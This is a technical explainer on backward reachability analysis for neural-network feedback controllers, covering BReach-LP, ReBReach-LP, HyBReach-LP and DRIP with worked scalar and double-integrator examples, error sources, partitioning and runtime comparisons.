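In the journal paper, Rober and colleagues identify two sources of error. The relaxation replaces π(x) with a range of inputs, which makes Q larger than P. The method then replaces Q with the smallest box around it, P̄, which is larger than Q.

The relaxation error tends to grow with network depth, because loose limits in one layer loosen the lines in the next. For the two-layer controller above, with x⁺ = x + u and X_T = [0, 1], the true P is [0, 0.5] and the LPs return [−0.4, 0.8]. Correcting the one loose limit on z₂ lowers the upper end from 0.8 to 2/3. Bounding several control inputs separately also adds some error. For example, if a network always sends the same command to two motors, the relaxed network may still allow the two commands to differ.

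The double integrator gives an example that isolates the box error. Take the target [4.5, 5] × [−0.25, 0.25] again, ignore X, and suppose that the network outputs 0 throughout R̄ because all its ReLUs are off there. CROWN's bounds are then exact, so Q = P. A state leads into the target if 4.5 ≤ p + v ≤ 5 and −0.25 ≤ v ≤ 0.25. These states form a parallelogram of area 0.25, but the LPs return the box [4.25, 5.25] × [−0.25, 0.25], which has area 0.5. Half of the box therefore consists of states that miss the target, such as (5.25, 0.25), which moves to position 5.5.

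Solving extra LPs can reduce this error, although a better relaxation cannot. The proof holds for any objective that is linear in the state. In this example, minimising and maximising p + v would add the constraint 4.5 ≤ p + v ≤ 5 and recover P exactly. In general, useful objectives are harder to guess. Rober and colleagues use only boxes and leave other shapes to future work.

The errors that they report for their algorithms have to be read with this in mind. They define the error as

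(area of P̄ − area of P's own box) / area of P's own box,

where P's own box is the smallest box around P, which they estimate by simulating sampled states. For a single step, this formula measures only the effect of the relaxation. It gives 0 for the double integrator above, although half of the reported box is safe. For the scalar example it gives 0.375, with lengths in place of areas.

### The earlier formula for inner bounds

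The first two steps of the procedure come from the 2021 paper by Everett and colleagues. In the third step, they instead computed an inner bound, using an explicit formula that needs no further LPs.

Let B⁺ and B⁻ contain the positive and negative entries of B. At a given state x, the relaxed network can push each entry of the next state no higher than

hi(x) = Ax + c + B⁺(Ψx + α) + B⁻(Φx + β)

and no lower than

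lo(x) = Ax + c + B⁺(Φx + β) + B⁻(Ψx + α).

If the target is the box from T₋ to T₊, the inner bound consists of the states in R̄ that satisfy

T₋ ≤ lo(x) and hi(x) ≤ T₊.

These are linear inequalities in x alone, so they describe a polytope directly. At each state in this polytope, every input in the relaxed range keeps the next state within the target, so the state belongs to P. In the scalar example, lo(x) = 1.5x and hi(x) = (4x + 1)/3, and the conditions give 0 ≤ x ≤ 1/2, which is inside P = [0, 2/3]. The inner bound may be empty even when P is not.

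This set is not an outer bound because it misses states such as x = 0.6. The real controller moves that state to 0.9, inside the target, but the relaxed range also includes inputs that would move it past 1.

For an outer bound, each state needs only one suitable input in the range. Reversing the comparisons, to require only hi(x) ≥ T₋ and lo(x) ≤ T₊, therefore also gives an outer bound. With more than one state variable, this bound can be looser than the one from the LPs, because a different input can satisfy the condition for each variable. In the scalar example, both methods give [−1/4, 2/3].

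Suppose that the double integrator's target is the single state p = 0, v = 0 and that the relaxed range is [−1, 1] at every state. At p = −1 and v = 1, an input of 0 would bring the position to 0, and an input of −1 would bring the velocity to 0. The reversed formula accepts this state, although no single input does both. The LPs reject this state paired with any input, because the same u appears in the equations for position and velocity. The inner formula doesn't have this problem, because it requires every input to satisfy all the conditions, and checking them one at a time then gives the same answer as checking them together.

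An explicit formula for an outer bound is still possible if the analyst accepts separate conditions for each side of the target. Everett and colleagues later used such a formula in DRIP.

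## Chaining steps and tightening the result: ReBReach-LP and HyBReach-LP

One step of the double integrator lasts one second, so a one-step bound covers only the states that lead into the obstacle one second later. To look further back, let P₋ₖ be the set of states from which the controller brings the machine into the target exactly k steps later. P₋₁ is the set P of the previous examples, and P₋₂ contains the states that the controller sends into P₋₁. If we knew P₋₁ exactly, we could find P₋₂ by solving the one-step problem again with P₋₁ as the target. BReach-LP uses the box P̄₋₁ as the target instead.

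In the conference paper, Rober and colleagues start from P̄₀ = X_T. At each step they take the latest box as the target, compute a new R̄ from the control limits, relax the network over R̄ and solve the LPs for the next box. They repeat this for the τ steps the analyst wants to cover. If the analyst has split R̄ into cells, each step produces a union of boxes, and the algorithm encloses the union in one box before the next step because the LPs need a convex target. Rober (2023) uses the name BReach-LP for the whole family of methods in *BReach-LP*, a thesis with soundness proofs for four variants. Here the name means only this basic version.

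The boxes remain outer bounds. A state in P₋₂ moves into P₋₁ and therefore into P̄₋₁. This makes it a one-step predecessor of P̄₋₁, so it lies in P̄₋₂ by the one-step guarantee. The same argument works for every further step.

In the scalar example, with x⁺ = x + u and π(x) = 0.5 · max(0, x), the first box was P̄₋₁ = [−1/4, 2/3]. With this as the target and inputs between −1 and 1, R̄₋₂ = [−5/4, 5/3]. Over that interval, CROWN gives

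0.5x ≤ u ≤ (2/7)x + 5/14,

and the LPs return P̄₋₂ = [−17/36, 4/9], or about [−0.472, 0.444]. The true set is P₋₂ = [0, 4/9], since two steps multiply a positive state by 2.25. The excess below zero has almost doubled, from 0.25 to 0.472. Part of the increase comes from relaxing the network again. The rest comes from the target, which now includes the states between −1/4 and 0, although the real controller leaves all of them where they are.

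### The wrapping effect

With more than one state variable, errors build up even when the relaxation is perfect. Suppose that the double integrator's network computes u = −0.5p − v throughout a large operating region, because its ReLUs never switch there, and that U contains all these outputs. CROWN's bounds are then exact. Substituting the controller into the equations of motion gives

p⁺ = 0.75p + 0.5v, v⁺ = −0.5p,

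and solving backwards gives

p = −2v⁺, v = 2p⁺ + 3v⁺.

Let the target be the square in which p and v both lie between −1 and 1. P₋₁ is a parallelogram of area 16. The smallest box around it, with p between −2 and 2 and v between −5 and 5, has area 40. The box adds states such as its corner (2, 5), which moves to (4, −1) and misses the target.

BReach-LP now treats the whole box as the target, including that corner. The corner's predecessor is (−10, 19), so BReach-LP includes this state in P̄₋₂, although the machine goes from there to (2, 5) and then to (4, −1). The next box contains predecessors of such states, and so on:

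| Steps back | Smallest box around the true set | BReach-LP's box | Excess area relative to the true set's box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p within ±2, v within ±5 | the same | 0 |
| 2 | p within ±10, v within ±11 | p within ±10, v within ±19 | 0.73 |
| 3 | p within ±22, v within ±13 | p within ±38, v within ±77 | 9.2 |

Each LP gives the correct result for its target. Error arises because the target is a box around the previous result, and the dynamics tilt and stretch the box's corners along with the rest of it.

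This is the wrapping effect, a long-standing problem for interval methods that enclose a system's state in a box at each step. *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect* illustrates it with a rotation by 45 degrees about the origin. Eight such rotations return a square to where it started, but drawing a new box after each one doubles the area, so the final box has 256 times the area of the square. The excess can therefore grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the motion doesn't stretch the set.

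### ReBReach-LP: a second pass

ReBReach-LP first runs BReach-LP over the whole horizon. It then goes through the steps again and makes two changes.

It relaxes the network over each box P̄₋ₖ from the first pass instead of over the larger R̄₋ₖ. In the scalar example, this reduces the largest gap between the ReLU and its upper line at the second step from 0.71 to 0.23.

It also replaces the single-step constraints with constraints on the whole path to the target. To bound the states k steps back, the LPs have a separate state xᵢ and input uᵢ for every time i from −k to −1, and require

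- xᵢ ∈ P̄ᵢ,
- Φᵢxᵢ + βᵢ ≤ uᵢ ≤ Ψᵢxᵢ + αᵢ,
- xᵢ₊₁ = Axᵢ + Buᵢ + c,

together with x₀ ∈ X_T. The matrices and vectors in the second line are CROWN's bounds over P̄ᵢ, which BReach-LP computes and stores during the first pass. As before, the LPs minimise and maximise each entry of the state of interest, x₋ₖ. The other states and inputs are there only to ensure that the path reaches the original target.

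In the linear example above, these constraints eliminate the wrapping error. The LPs for two steps back exclude (−10, 19) because the path from it ends at (4, −1), outside X_T. They return the smallest possible box, with p within ±10 and v within ±11.

The journal paper by Rober and colleagues calls the one-step-at-a-time approach "concrete" and the joint approach "symbolic". It writes out the full chain of constraints. The corresponding formula in the conference paper contains only the first link, from x₋ₖ into the next box, although that paper's text describes the whole chain to the target.

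In the scalar example, the stored upper bound on the input over P̄₋₁ = [−1/4, 2/3] is (4x + 1)/11, so x₋₁ can reach the target only if x₋₁ + (4x₋₁ + 1)/11 ≥ 0, which means x₋₁ ≥ −1/15. The LPs for x₋₂ therefore require x₋₁ ≥ −1/15 rather than x₋₁ ≥ −1/4, and they return about [−0.146, 0.444]. The lower end would be −0.293 with only the first link, and it was −0.472 with BReach-LP.

The refined box still contains P₋ₖ because the real machine's path from any state in P₋ₖ to the target satisfies every constraint in the LPs. At each time i, the machine's state belongs to Pᵢ and so lies in the first-pass box P̄ᵢ. CROWN's stored bounds hold everywhere in that box, so the network's actual output satisfies them. The path also obeys the dynamics and ends in X_T. The minimum and maximum that the LPs find therefore cannot exclude the path's first state. The refined box also cannot be larger than the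 old one, because x₋ₖ ∈ P̄₋ₖ is among the constraints.

The second pass starts two steps back and leaves P̄₋₁ unchanged, so for the one-step question ReBReach-LP returns the same set as BReach-LP. The proof also covers the first step, so skipping it is a design choice. In the scalar example, running the second pass on that step would shrink P̄₋₁ from [−1/4, 2/3] to [−1/15, 2/3].

### HyBReach-LP: the same constraints in one pass

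When BReach-LP reaches step k, it already has the boxes for all the steps between k and the target. HyBReach-LP, which Rober and colleagues introduced in the journal paper, uses these boxes to impose the whole chain of constraints when it first computes P̄₋ₖ, so it doesn't need a second pass.

At that point P̄₋ₖ does not exist, so the network's bounds for the earliest input must come from R̄₋ₖ, as in BReach-LP. The stored bounds over the boxes already found constrain the later inputs u₋ₖ₊₁, …, u₋₁. After computing P̄₋ₖ, HyBReach-LP runs CROWN over it and stores the result for the remaining steps.

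The proof is the same except for the earliest state. That state moves into P̄₋ₖ₊₁, so it lies in R̄₋ₖ if it is in X and the controller's output stays within the control limits. The bounds over R̄₋ₖ therefore hold for it.

HyBReach-LP gives up the relaxation over P̄₋ₖ for the step it is working on. In return, it passes a tighter box to the next step, which makes the next R̄ smaller. ReBReach-LP does not have this advantage, because its second pass keeps using the boxes and stored bounds from the first. The scalar example, without cells, shows both effects:

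| | Two steps back | Three steps back |
|---|---|---|
| True set | [0, 0.444] | [0, 0.296] |
| BReach-LP | [−0.472, 0.444] | [−0.671, 0.444] |
| HyBReach-LP | [−0.330, 0.444] | [−0.374, 0.296] |
| ReBReach-LP | [−0.146, 0.444] | [−0.233, 0.444] |

ReBReach-LP has the shortest interval two steps back, but HyBReach-LP's is slightly shorter three steps back, at 0.670 against 0.677. The first-pass box at that step extends further below zero than above it, so CROWN's rule uses a flat line as the ReLU's lower bound. The relaxed network can then output 0 at a positive state, where the real network would push the state upwards and out of the target. The upper end of ReBReach-LP's interval is therefore loose. The second pass usually helps, but it is not guaranteed to give a tighter result than a single pass with the chained constraints.

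Neither method removes the relaxation error at later steps. The chained LPs still allow inputs that the network would not output, as long as those inputs are within the stored bounds, so some error remains even when the analyst splits R̄₋ₖ into very small cells.

### What the joint constraints cost

For n state variables, N cells at each step and a horizon of τ steps, the papers count the following numbers of LPs:

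- BReach-LP: 2nNτ
- ReBReach-LP: 2nN(2τ − 1)
- HyBReach-LP: 2nNτ

The LP count for ReBReach-LP has a factor of 2τ − 1 instead of 2τ because its second pass skips the first step. For the double integrator with 16 cells and five steps, BReach-LP and HyBReach-LP would each need 320 LPs, and ReBReach-LP would need 576. These formulas again exclude the LPs for R̄.

The LPs also differ in size, which their counts don't show. Each of BReach-LP's LPs has n + m unknowns, where m is the number of inputs, while an LP that chains k steps has k(n + m). For the double integrator, that is 15 unknowns at the fifth step instead of 3. With the chained constraints, extending the horizon from five steps to ten doubles the number of LPs but multiplies their total number of unknowns by almost four.

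This growth is manageable because LPs are fast to solve, which is Rober and colleagues' stated reason for chaining every step in the linear case. With binary variables, each added step would also add another copy of the network's ReLUs, so joint constraints would become slow to solve after far fewer steps.

The same choice arises in forward analysis. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, connect the controller and the dynamics at all time steps in a single graph. Bounds on a later state can then account for its dependence on earlier states, which would be lost if each step had a separate box. Their algorithm tightens these bounds further by splitting ReLUs and regions of states, and it processes the resulting subproblems in parallel on graphics processors.

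*Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (2024) argues that joint propagation and partitioning take so much computation that they often suit only simple problems. Its method instead tightens the forward sets only where the safety constraints require it. In its experiments, other approaches either failed to verify the system or took up to 60 times as long and used up to 40 times the memory.

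### Results for the double integrator

Both papers by Rober and colleagues test the algorithms on the double integrator with the controller that has two hidden layers of five neurons. They measure the error at the last step as they do for a single step, dividing the excess area of the algorithm's box by the area of the smallest box around the true set. They estimate that smallest box from samples, which can miss the edges of the set, so it may be slightly too small and the reported error slightly too large. The conference paper's formula swaps the two areas in the numerator, which would make every error negative. The journal paper corrects this.

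In the conference paper, the final error falls by 88 per cent, from 21.96 with BReach-LP to 2.74 with ReBReach-LP. An error of 21.96 means that the computed box has almost 23 times the area of the true set's box, as if each side were 4.8 times as long as it should be. At an error of 2.74, each side would be 1.9 times as long. The runtime rises by a factor of 2.5, from 1.349 to 3.383 seconds. The number of LPs less than doubles, so much of the remaining increase probably comes from the larger size of the chained LPs.

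Rober and colleagues attribute the improvement both to the additional constraints and to the additional partitioning in the second pass, and this comparison cannot separate the two. The journal paper's results help, because HyBReach-LP adds the chained constraints without a second pass:

| Algorithm | Runtime with the original code (s) | Runtime with the improved code (s) | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
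| BReach-LP | 1.540 ± 0.062 | 0.855 ± 0.014 | 24.5 |
| HyBReach-LP | 2.243 ± 0.043 | 0.838 ± 0.040 | 4.68 |
| ReBReach-LP | 3.410 ± 0.036 | 1.425 ± 0.043 | 2.97 |

HyBReach-LP achieves 92 per cent of the error reduction that ReBReach-LP does. On this problem, therefore, most of the reduction comes from requiring the path to reach the original target and from the smaller regions that result, and much less comes from relaxing the network a second time.

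Figures from the two papers should not be mixed in one comparison, because they differ even for the same algorithm and controller. One paper reports an error of 21.96 for BReach-LP and 2.74 for ReBReach-LP, and the other reports 24.5 and 2.97. If each paper used one random sample of the true set for all its algorithms, a new sample would change the ratio of estimated to true area by the same factor for both algorithms. But the ratio rises by 11 per cent for BReach-LP and by 6 per cent for ReBReach-LP, so some other setting must also have changed.

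The improved code uses disciplined parametric programming, which prepares the LPs once and re-solves them with new numbers. It also skips LPs that cannot enlarge the box. With these changes, HyBReach-LP runs as fast as BReach-LP with less than a fifth of the error, so it is clearly the better of the two here. Rober and colleagues recommend HyBReach-LP as "the go-to strategy", but its advantage over ReBReach-LP is less clear. ReBReach-LP takes about 0.6 seconds longer than HyBReach-LP and has over a third less error, and with the improved code it runs faster than BReach-LP did originally. Which of them is better depends on whether HyBReach-LP could reduce the error more by using those 0.6 seconds to split the region into more cells.

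## Splitting the region and the target into cells

With all three LP methods, the analyst can split R̄ into cells and relax the network over each one. Smaller cells give tighter bounds for two reasons. If a ReLU switches inside a cell, the upper line of its relaxation exceeds it by at most a quarter of the width of its input range, so the gap shrinks with the cell. A ReLU that doesn't switch inside the cell needs no approximation, and the smaller the cells, the more of them contain no switch. Both effects also tighten the bounds in later layers.

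In the scalar example, with x⁺ = x + u, X_T = [0, 1] and π(x) = 0.5 · max(0, x), the LPs over the whole of R̄ = [−1, 2] returned [−1/4, 2/3]. Cutting R̄ at its midpoint gives two cells:

- On [0.5, 2] the neuron is always on, so u = 0.5x exactly. The LPs return [0.5, 2/3].
- On [−1, 0.5] the neuron can switch. Its upper line gives u ≤ (x + 1)/6, and the next state can reach 0 only if x + (x + 1)/6 ≥ 0, so x ≥ −1/7. CROWN's rule picks the flat lower line, u ≥ 0, and the LPs return [−1/7, 0.5].

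Together the cells give [−1/7, 2/3]. Cutting at 0, where the ReLU has its kink, gives a tighter bound. The neuron is off throughout [−1, 0] and on throughout [0, 2], so both relaxations are exact. The cells contribute {0} and [0, 2/3], whose union is P.

The union of the boxes contains P wherever the analyst places the cuts, as long as the cells cover R̄. Any state x in P lies in R̄ and therefore in at least one cell. That cell's box contains x by the same proof as for an undivided R̄.

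Each cell's LPs should also require x to stay in the cell. Without this constraint, the result is still a valid outer bound, but it can be looser. With the cut at 0, for example, the bounds for the left cell give u = 0, and LPs that applied them to all of R̄ would return [0, 1] instead of the single state 0. The listing in the conference paper by Rober and colleagues mistakenly passes R̄ to the LPs instead of the cell.

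A simpler method would compute where each cell goes in one step and keep the cells that might touch the target. Rober and colleagues chose LPs over this forward check because it works well only if the cuts happen to follow the right boundaries. In the scalar example, for instance, the cell [−1, 0.5] moves to [−1, 0.75] and the cell [0.5, 2] moves to [0.75, 3]. Both resulting intervals overlap the target, so the forward check would keep both cells whole and rule out no states.

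With several state variables, splitting into cells also reduces the error from reporting a box. For the double integrator whose network outputs 0 and the target [4.5, 5] × [−0.25, 0.25], P is a parallelogram of area 0.25, and one box around it has area 0.5. If the analyst cuts R̄ into 20 equal strips by velocity, four of them cover P, and the union of their boxes has area 0.3125. For a one-step question, the analyst can report this union. The multi-step algorithms lose the benefit when they enclose the union in one box before the next step.

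### Uniform grids

The conference paper uses the simplest scheme, a uniform grid. The analyst chooses how many pieces to cut each variable's range into, so the setting [2, 3] splits a two-dimensional R̄ into six cells.

More cells don't always give a tighter answer. In the scalar example, three equal cells give the exact set because one of the cuts falls at 0, where the kink is. Four equal cells put the kink inside [−0.25, 0.5] and give the looser answer [−1/16, 2/3]. In general, when the kink is inside a cell [−a, b], the lower end of the answer is −ab/(2a + 3b). The excess below zero is never more than about a tenth of that cell's width, so it shrinks toward zero as the cells get narrower.

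The weakness of the scheme is that the number of cells is the product of the numbers of pieces for each variable. Ten pieces per variable give 100 cells for the double integrator and a million for a machine with six state variables. Halving the width of every cell in each dimension multiplies the count by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six. Rober and colleagues say that the computation their algorithm requires grows linearly with the state dimension, but this holds only for a fixed number of cells. They add that the number of cells can grow quickly with dimension and that more efficient partitioning needs further work.

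Most of the work on a uniform grid is wasted. In the double integrator example, P fills a twentieth of R̄. The LPs for cells far from P soon become infeasible, and cutting those cells further changes nothing. Cells deep inside P don't affect the final box either, because the box depends only on the extreme values of each variable. Cuts are useful near the edges of P, where a uniform grid puts few of its cells.

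### Guided partitioning

The journal paper replaces the grid with a procedure that decides where to cut as it goes. The analyst sets a maximum number of cells and a minimum cell volume. Rober and colleagues then proceed as follows:

1. Start with a list that contains one cell, R̄.
2. Draw random states from R̄, simulate the real controller from each, and keep those that reach the target. Draw the smallest box Q around them. For a set k steps back, the simulation runs for k steps.
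3. Take the cell that is farthest from Q and cut it in two. If it contains any of the sampled states that reached the target, place the cut so that they all end up on one side. Otherwise, cut the cell in half.
4. Check whether each new cell can satisfy the LP constraints. If it can't, or if it is below the minimum volume, never cut it again.
5. Put both cells back in the list, ordered by distance from Q, and return to step 3. Stop when the list is full or when no remaining cell is worth cutting.

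The cells then go through CROWN and the LPs as before.

Suppose the successful samples in the scalar example run from 0.01 to 0.66, and the first two cuts are at those values. The relaxation is exact on the middle cell, [0.01, 0.66], and the right-hand cell, [0.66, 2]. The left-hand cell, [−1, 0.01], contains the kink, but the kink is so close to the cell's edge that the lower bound is −0.005. The three cells give [−0.005, 0.667], a much closer fit than the four equal cells gave.

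The guarantee holds even if the random samples miss some states, because the samples affect only the position of the cuts. The cells still cover R̄, and every cell still gets valid bounds. The algorithm discards a cell only when its constraints have no solution, which proves that no state in the cell belongs to the set. If the samples in the scalar example had run only from 0.3 to 0.5, cuts at those values would have given [−0.103, 0.667], which is looser but still contains P.

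The samples also show that splitting inside Q cannot shrink the answer. Any valid answer must contain all the sampled states that reached the target, and since the answer is a box, it must contain all of Q. Rober and colleagues justify this by calling Q an under-approximation of the true set, which is not quite right, because a box around samples can include states that miss the target. The argument needs only that the answer and Q are both boxes.

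Sampling becomes less informative as the number of variables grows. If P fills 1/20 of R̄ for one double integrator, it fills 1/8,000 of R̄ for three independent copies, one for each direction in space. Ten thousand random states from R̄ would then include about one in P. The guarantee still holds, but Q gives little guidance.

On the double integrator, Rober and colleagues compared guided and uniform partitioning against the result of a 100 × 100 uniform grid, which they treated as the best their method could do. Guided partitioning matched that result in about 2 seconds, while a uniform 12 × 12 grid took about 5 seconds and did not match it.

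### Fewer and faster linear programs

The improved code that shortened the double integrator runs relies on two changes, neither of which affects the answer.

SkipLP relies on the algorithm building its box one cell at a time. If the lower corner of a new cell already lies inside the current box, no state in the cell can extend the box downwards in any variable, so the algorithm skips the minimisations. It skips the maximisations if the upper corner lies inside. When the scalar example is cut at its midpoint, the left-hand cell gives [−1/7, 0.5]. The right-hand cell starts at 0.5, which is already in the box, so only its maximisation remains.

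The experiments use cvxpy, a Python tool that translates an optimisation problem from readable formulas into the form a solver needs. Repeating this translation thousands of times is slow and mostly redundant, because the LPs for different cells share the same structure and differ only in their numbers. Disciplined parametric programming lets cvxpy do the translation only once.

Rober and colleagues measured the effect of each change on the six-dimensional quadrotor, whose controller has two hidden layers of 20 ReLUs. They ran HyBReach-LP in every case. The uniform grid cut each variable's range into five, the smallest number with which it could certify that the quadrotor avoids its obstacle:

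| Configuration | Cells per step | Runtime (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid | 5⁶ = 15,625 | 3,796 |
| Uniform grid, parametric programming | 15,625 | 2,064 |
| Uniform grid, parametric programming, SkipLP | 15,625 | 1,365 |
| Guided cells, parametric programming, SkipLP | at most 750 | 28 |

The total speed-up is a factor of 136. Parametric programming accounts for a factor of 1.8, SkipLP for 1.5 and guided partitioning for 49. By the papers' formula, one step needs 187,500 LPs over the uniform grid and 9,000 with 750 cells. The number of cells falls by a factor of 21, which is less than 49, so the time per cell must have fallen too if all 750 cells were used. Rober and colleagues don't explain this, but 750 is only a maximum, and guided partitioning may have stopped before reaching it.

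These factors depend on the order in which the changes were added. No run used guided cells alone, so the table doesn't show how much the other two changes add once the cells are well placed. The quadrotor is also a favourable case for a six-dimensional system, because its dynamics are three separate double integrators that only the controller connects.

### Why the error stops falling

For a single step, the relaxation error approaches zero as the cells shrink, because CROWN's bounds tighten around the network's output and the result approaches the smallest box around P. This does not hold further back in time. On the double integrator, the error five steps back levels off above zero, even with guided cells or the 10,000 cells of the 100 × 100 grid.

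This happens because of the bounds that HyBReach-LP stores for later steps. When it computes P̄₋₂, the stored bounds for the following step must hold over all of P̄₋₁, because a state in any cell of R̄₋₂ might move to any part of P̄₋₁. The algorithm no longer has the tight bounds it found for individual cells while computing P̄₋₁.

The linear loop used earlier to illustrate the wrapping effect provides a numerical example of this. The double integrator's network computes u = −0.5p − v, and the target is the square in which p and v both lie between −1 and 1. With fine cells, P̄₋₁ is the smallest box around the true set, with p within ±2 and v within ±5. Suppose the stored bounds over this box are loose and allow any input within 1.5 of the network's output.

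At the state (−10, 13), the network outputs −8, and the machine moves to (−1, 5), which is in P̄₋₁. There the network outputs −4.5, and the machine moves to (1.75, 0.5), outside the target. But the stored bounds also permit an input of −6, which would take it to (1, −1), a corner of the target. The LPs therefore accept (−10, 13), and P̄₋₂ extends to v = ±13, although the true set extends only to ±11. Smaller cells in R̄₋₂ can't help, because the error occurs at the second step, and the LPs would reject nothing even with the network's exact output at the first step.

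In the journal paper, Rober and colleagues attribute the error floor to the shape of the sets. They show states that can step through all the boxes P̄₋ₖ to the target without passing through the true sets. In *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Everett and colleagues (2022) attribute the floor more to the stored relaxations, and they tested whether a better shape would be enough to remove it. They replaced the upright box at each step with the smallest rectangle at any angle, which fits the double integrator's slanted sets better, but the error still levelled off with up to 100 guided cells.

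The test shows that the floor isn't peculiar to upright boxes, but it doesn't show that shape is irrelevant, since a rotated rectangle is still only an approximation. The floor arises only when the shape is inexact and the stored bounds are loose. If P̄₋₁ were exactly P₋₁, every state in it would reach the target, so loose stored bounds couldn't admit a false one. If the stored bounds were exact, the LPs would reject any state in P̄₋₁ that misses the target, as they did for the linear loop when its relaxation was exact. A remedy can therefore improve either the shape or the bounds. In the hybrid-partitioning paper, Rober and colleagues also blame an imperfect shape combined with an inexact relaxation.

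### Splitting the target

To fix this, they also split the target X_T into cells, run the whole backward calculation for each cell, and take the union of the results. The guarantee still holds because any state that reaches the target must arrive in one of its cells, and the calculation for that cell includes that state.

A smaller target has a smaller set of predecessors at every step, so each stored relaxation only has to hold over a smaller box. In the linear loop, cutting the target into four equal squares halves the width of every box. If the looseness of the stored bounds halves too, the union for two steps back extends to v = ±12 instead of ±13. With sixteen squares it extends to ±11.5, and as the number of squares grows it approaches the true value of ±11.

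Splitting only the target works badly because the width of R̄ depends on the control limits as well as on the target. In the scalar example, R̄ is at least 2 wide however small the target cell is. Cutting X_T into [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] gives R̄ = [−1, 1.5] and R̄ = [−0.5, 2], for which the LPs return [−3/13, 1/3] and [3/14, 2/3]. The lower end of their union is about −0.231, compared with −0.25 with no cuts and −0.143 with a single cut in R̄. Even infinitely many target cells would raise it only to −0.2.

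HyBReach-LP+ splits both R̄ and the target. It divides the target into a uniform grid and runs HyBReach-LP with guided cells for each part. The cells in R̄ tighten the relaxation for the current step, and the cells in the target keep the stored relaxations tight for the steps after it. Each part of the target has its own boxes and stored bounds, and the algorithm merges the results only at the end.

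The number of LPs is 2n|S||Q|τ, where n is the number of state variables, |S| the number of cells in R̄, |Q| the number of cells in the target and τ the number of steps. Splitting the target need not slow the analysis if the analyst reduces |S| by the same factor. For the double integrator over five steps, 144 cells in R̄ with an undivided target require up to 2,880 LPs, as do 9 cells in R̄ with a 4 × 4 grid on the target.

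Rober and colleagues compared these options on the double integrator, averaging the error five steps back over five randomly placed targets:

- Target cells alone did worst.
- Cells in R̄ alone did better but levelled off. With 144 cells the error had reached its floor.
- With a 2 × 2 grid on the target, adding cells in R̄ reduced the error sharply until it levelled off again, this time lower down.
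- With 9 cells in R̄, refining the target kept reducing the error, and with a 4 × 4 grid it was close to zero.

Splitting both the region and the target gave nearly ten times less error than splitting either alone for the same computation time. Rober and colleagues did not see the error level off as they refined the target, but the scalar example suggests that it eventually would for any fixed number of cells in R̄, perhaps at a level below the errors they reached.

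The evidence comes from a system with two state variables, where a 4 × 4 grid has only 16 cells. The number of cells in a uniform grid on the target grows with dimension, as it does on R̄. Halving the quadrotor's target in each of its six variables would mean running the whole analysis 64 times. There is little reason to split the target for the one-step question, because it involves no stored relaxations and splitting R̄ is enough.

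### Splitting neurons instead of states

Guided partitioning delays the growth with dimension but doesn't prevent it. Albool and Shoukry (*BernBRS*, 2026) tried the journal paper's approach on far larger inputs. They study networks whose activations are Bernstein polynomials, smooth curves whose coefficients the network learns, and they adapted the CROWN-based method to these networks as a baseline. The task was to find which images in a small box around a test image keep the classifier's confidence margin above its median. This task involves no machine or time step, but it has the same form as finding P within a known region.

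In 105 of 108 runs, the baseline's outer bound was the entire box, despite a median of 4,095 cuts. This is because even the smallest images have 784 pixels, and 4,095 cuts are only enough to halve the ranges of 12 of them in every combination. If all pixels matter about equally, halving 12 ranges narrows the input range of a typical neuron by less than 1 per cent.

The test is also hard for any method that reports boxes. By design, about half of each region belongs to the true set. If the boundary is a flat plane through the centre and no single pixel dominates, the half on one side touches every face of the region, so the smallest box around it is the whole region. Even a perfect relaxation would have returned the same answer. The result is therefore weak evidence about controllers with two or six state variables.

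Albool and Shoukry improve on this by splitting on neurons as well as inputs. The cut at 0 in the scalar example was also a split on a neuron, because the neuron's input is x itself. With more variables, a ReLU in the first layer switches where w·x + b = 0, which is usually a slanted line or plane that the edges of box-shaped cells can't follow. Splitting on the neuron works for any slant because it adds w·x + b ≤ 0 as a constraint on one side and w·x + b ≥ 0 on the other.

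Their algorithm chooses between the two kinds of cut by estimating how much each would narrow the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the network's output. That gap is a sum of contributions, one per neuron. Halving one neuron's input range removes about three quarters of its contribution, because the error of a smooth activation shrinks with the square of the range. Halving one input's range reduces every neuron's contribution a little, depending on that input's share of the neuron's range. By this estimate, cutting the inputs tends to be better when there are few of them, as for the double integrator and the ground robot. With about 400 splits per run, some of which divide several neurons at once, the true set made up between 51 and 90 per cent of the outer bound on average, depending on the network and the images, while the baseline stayed at about 50 per cent.

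## Recomputing the region from the answer: DRIP, INVPROP and later methods

Splitting tightens the relaxation by cutting the region into smaller pieces. The region as a whole can also shrink. BReach-LP relaxes the network over R̄ because, at that point, no smaller set is certain to contain P. Once the LPs have returned P̄, such a set exists, and the analyst can relax the network again over P̄. ReBReach-LP does this once, from the second step back onwards. DRIP, by Everett and colleagues, repeats it within every step:

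1. Compute R̄ from the control limits and call it P̄⁰.
2. Relax the network over the latest set P̄ⁱ and bound P again, keeping only states in P̄ⁱ. The result is P̄ⁱ⁺¹.
3. Repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, or until the set hardly shrinks.

Every set in the sequence contains P, so the analyst can stop after any round and still have a valid outer bound. The proof is by induction. P̄⁰ contains P as long as the controller respects the control limits. If P̄ⁱ contains P, then CROWN's bounds over P̄ⁱ hold at every state in P, so the one-step proof applies with P̄ⁱ in place of R̄, and P̄ⁱ⁺¹ contains P. Each set also lies inside the one before, because step 2 keeps only states in P̄ⁱ. Without that condition, a smaller region could give a larger answer, since CROWN may use a different lower line for a neuron when the neuron's limits change.

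In the scalar example, with x⁺ = x + u, X_T = [0, 1] and π(x) = 0.5 · max(0, x), the true set is P = [0, 2/3]. The first round turns R̄ = [−1, 2] into [−1/4, 2/3]. From then on the upper end is exact, and a region [−a, 2/3] leads to a new lower end of −a/(3a + 3). The lower end therefore moves through

−1, −1/4, −1/15, −1/48, −1/147, …

and each round removes more than two thirds of the remaining error.

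The starting region matters little here. If we start from [−100, 100] instead of R̄, the lower end moves to −20, then to about −0.317 and −0.080, which adds about one round. But the starting region must be bounded, because otherwise the ReLU has no upper line in the first round.

### Where the loop can stop short

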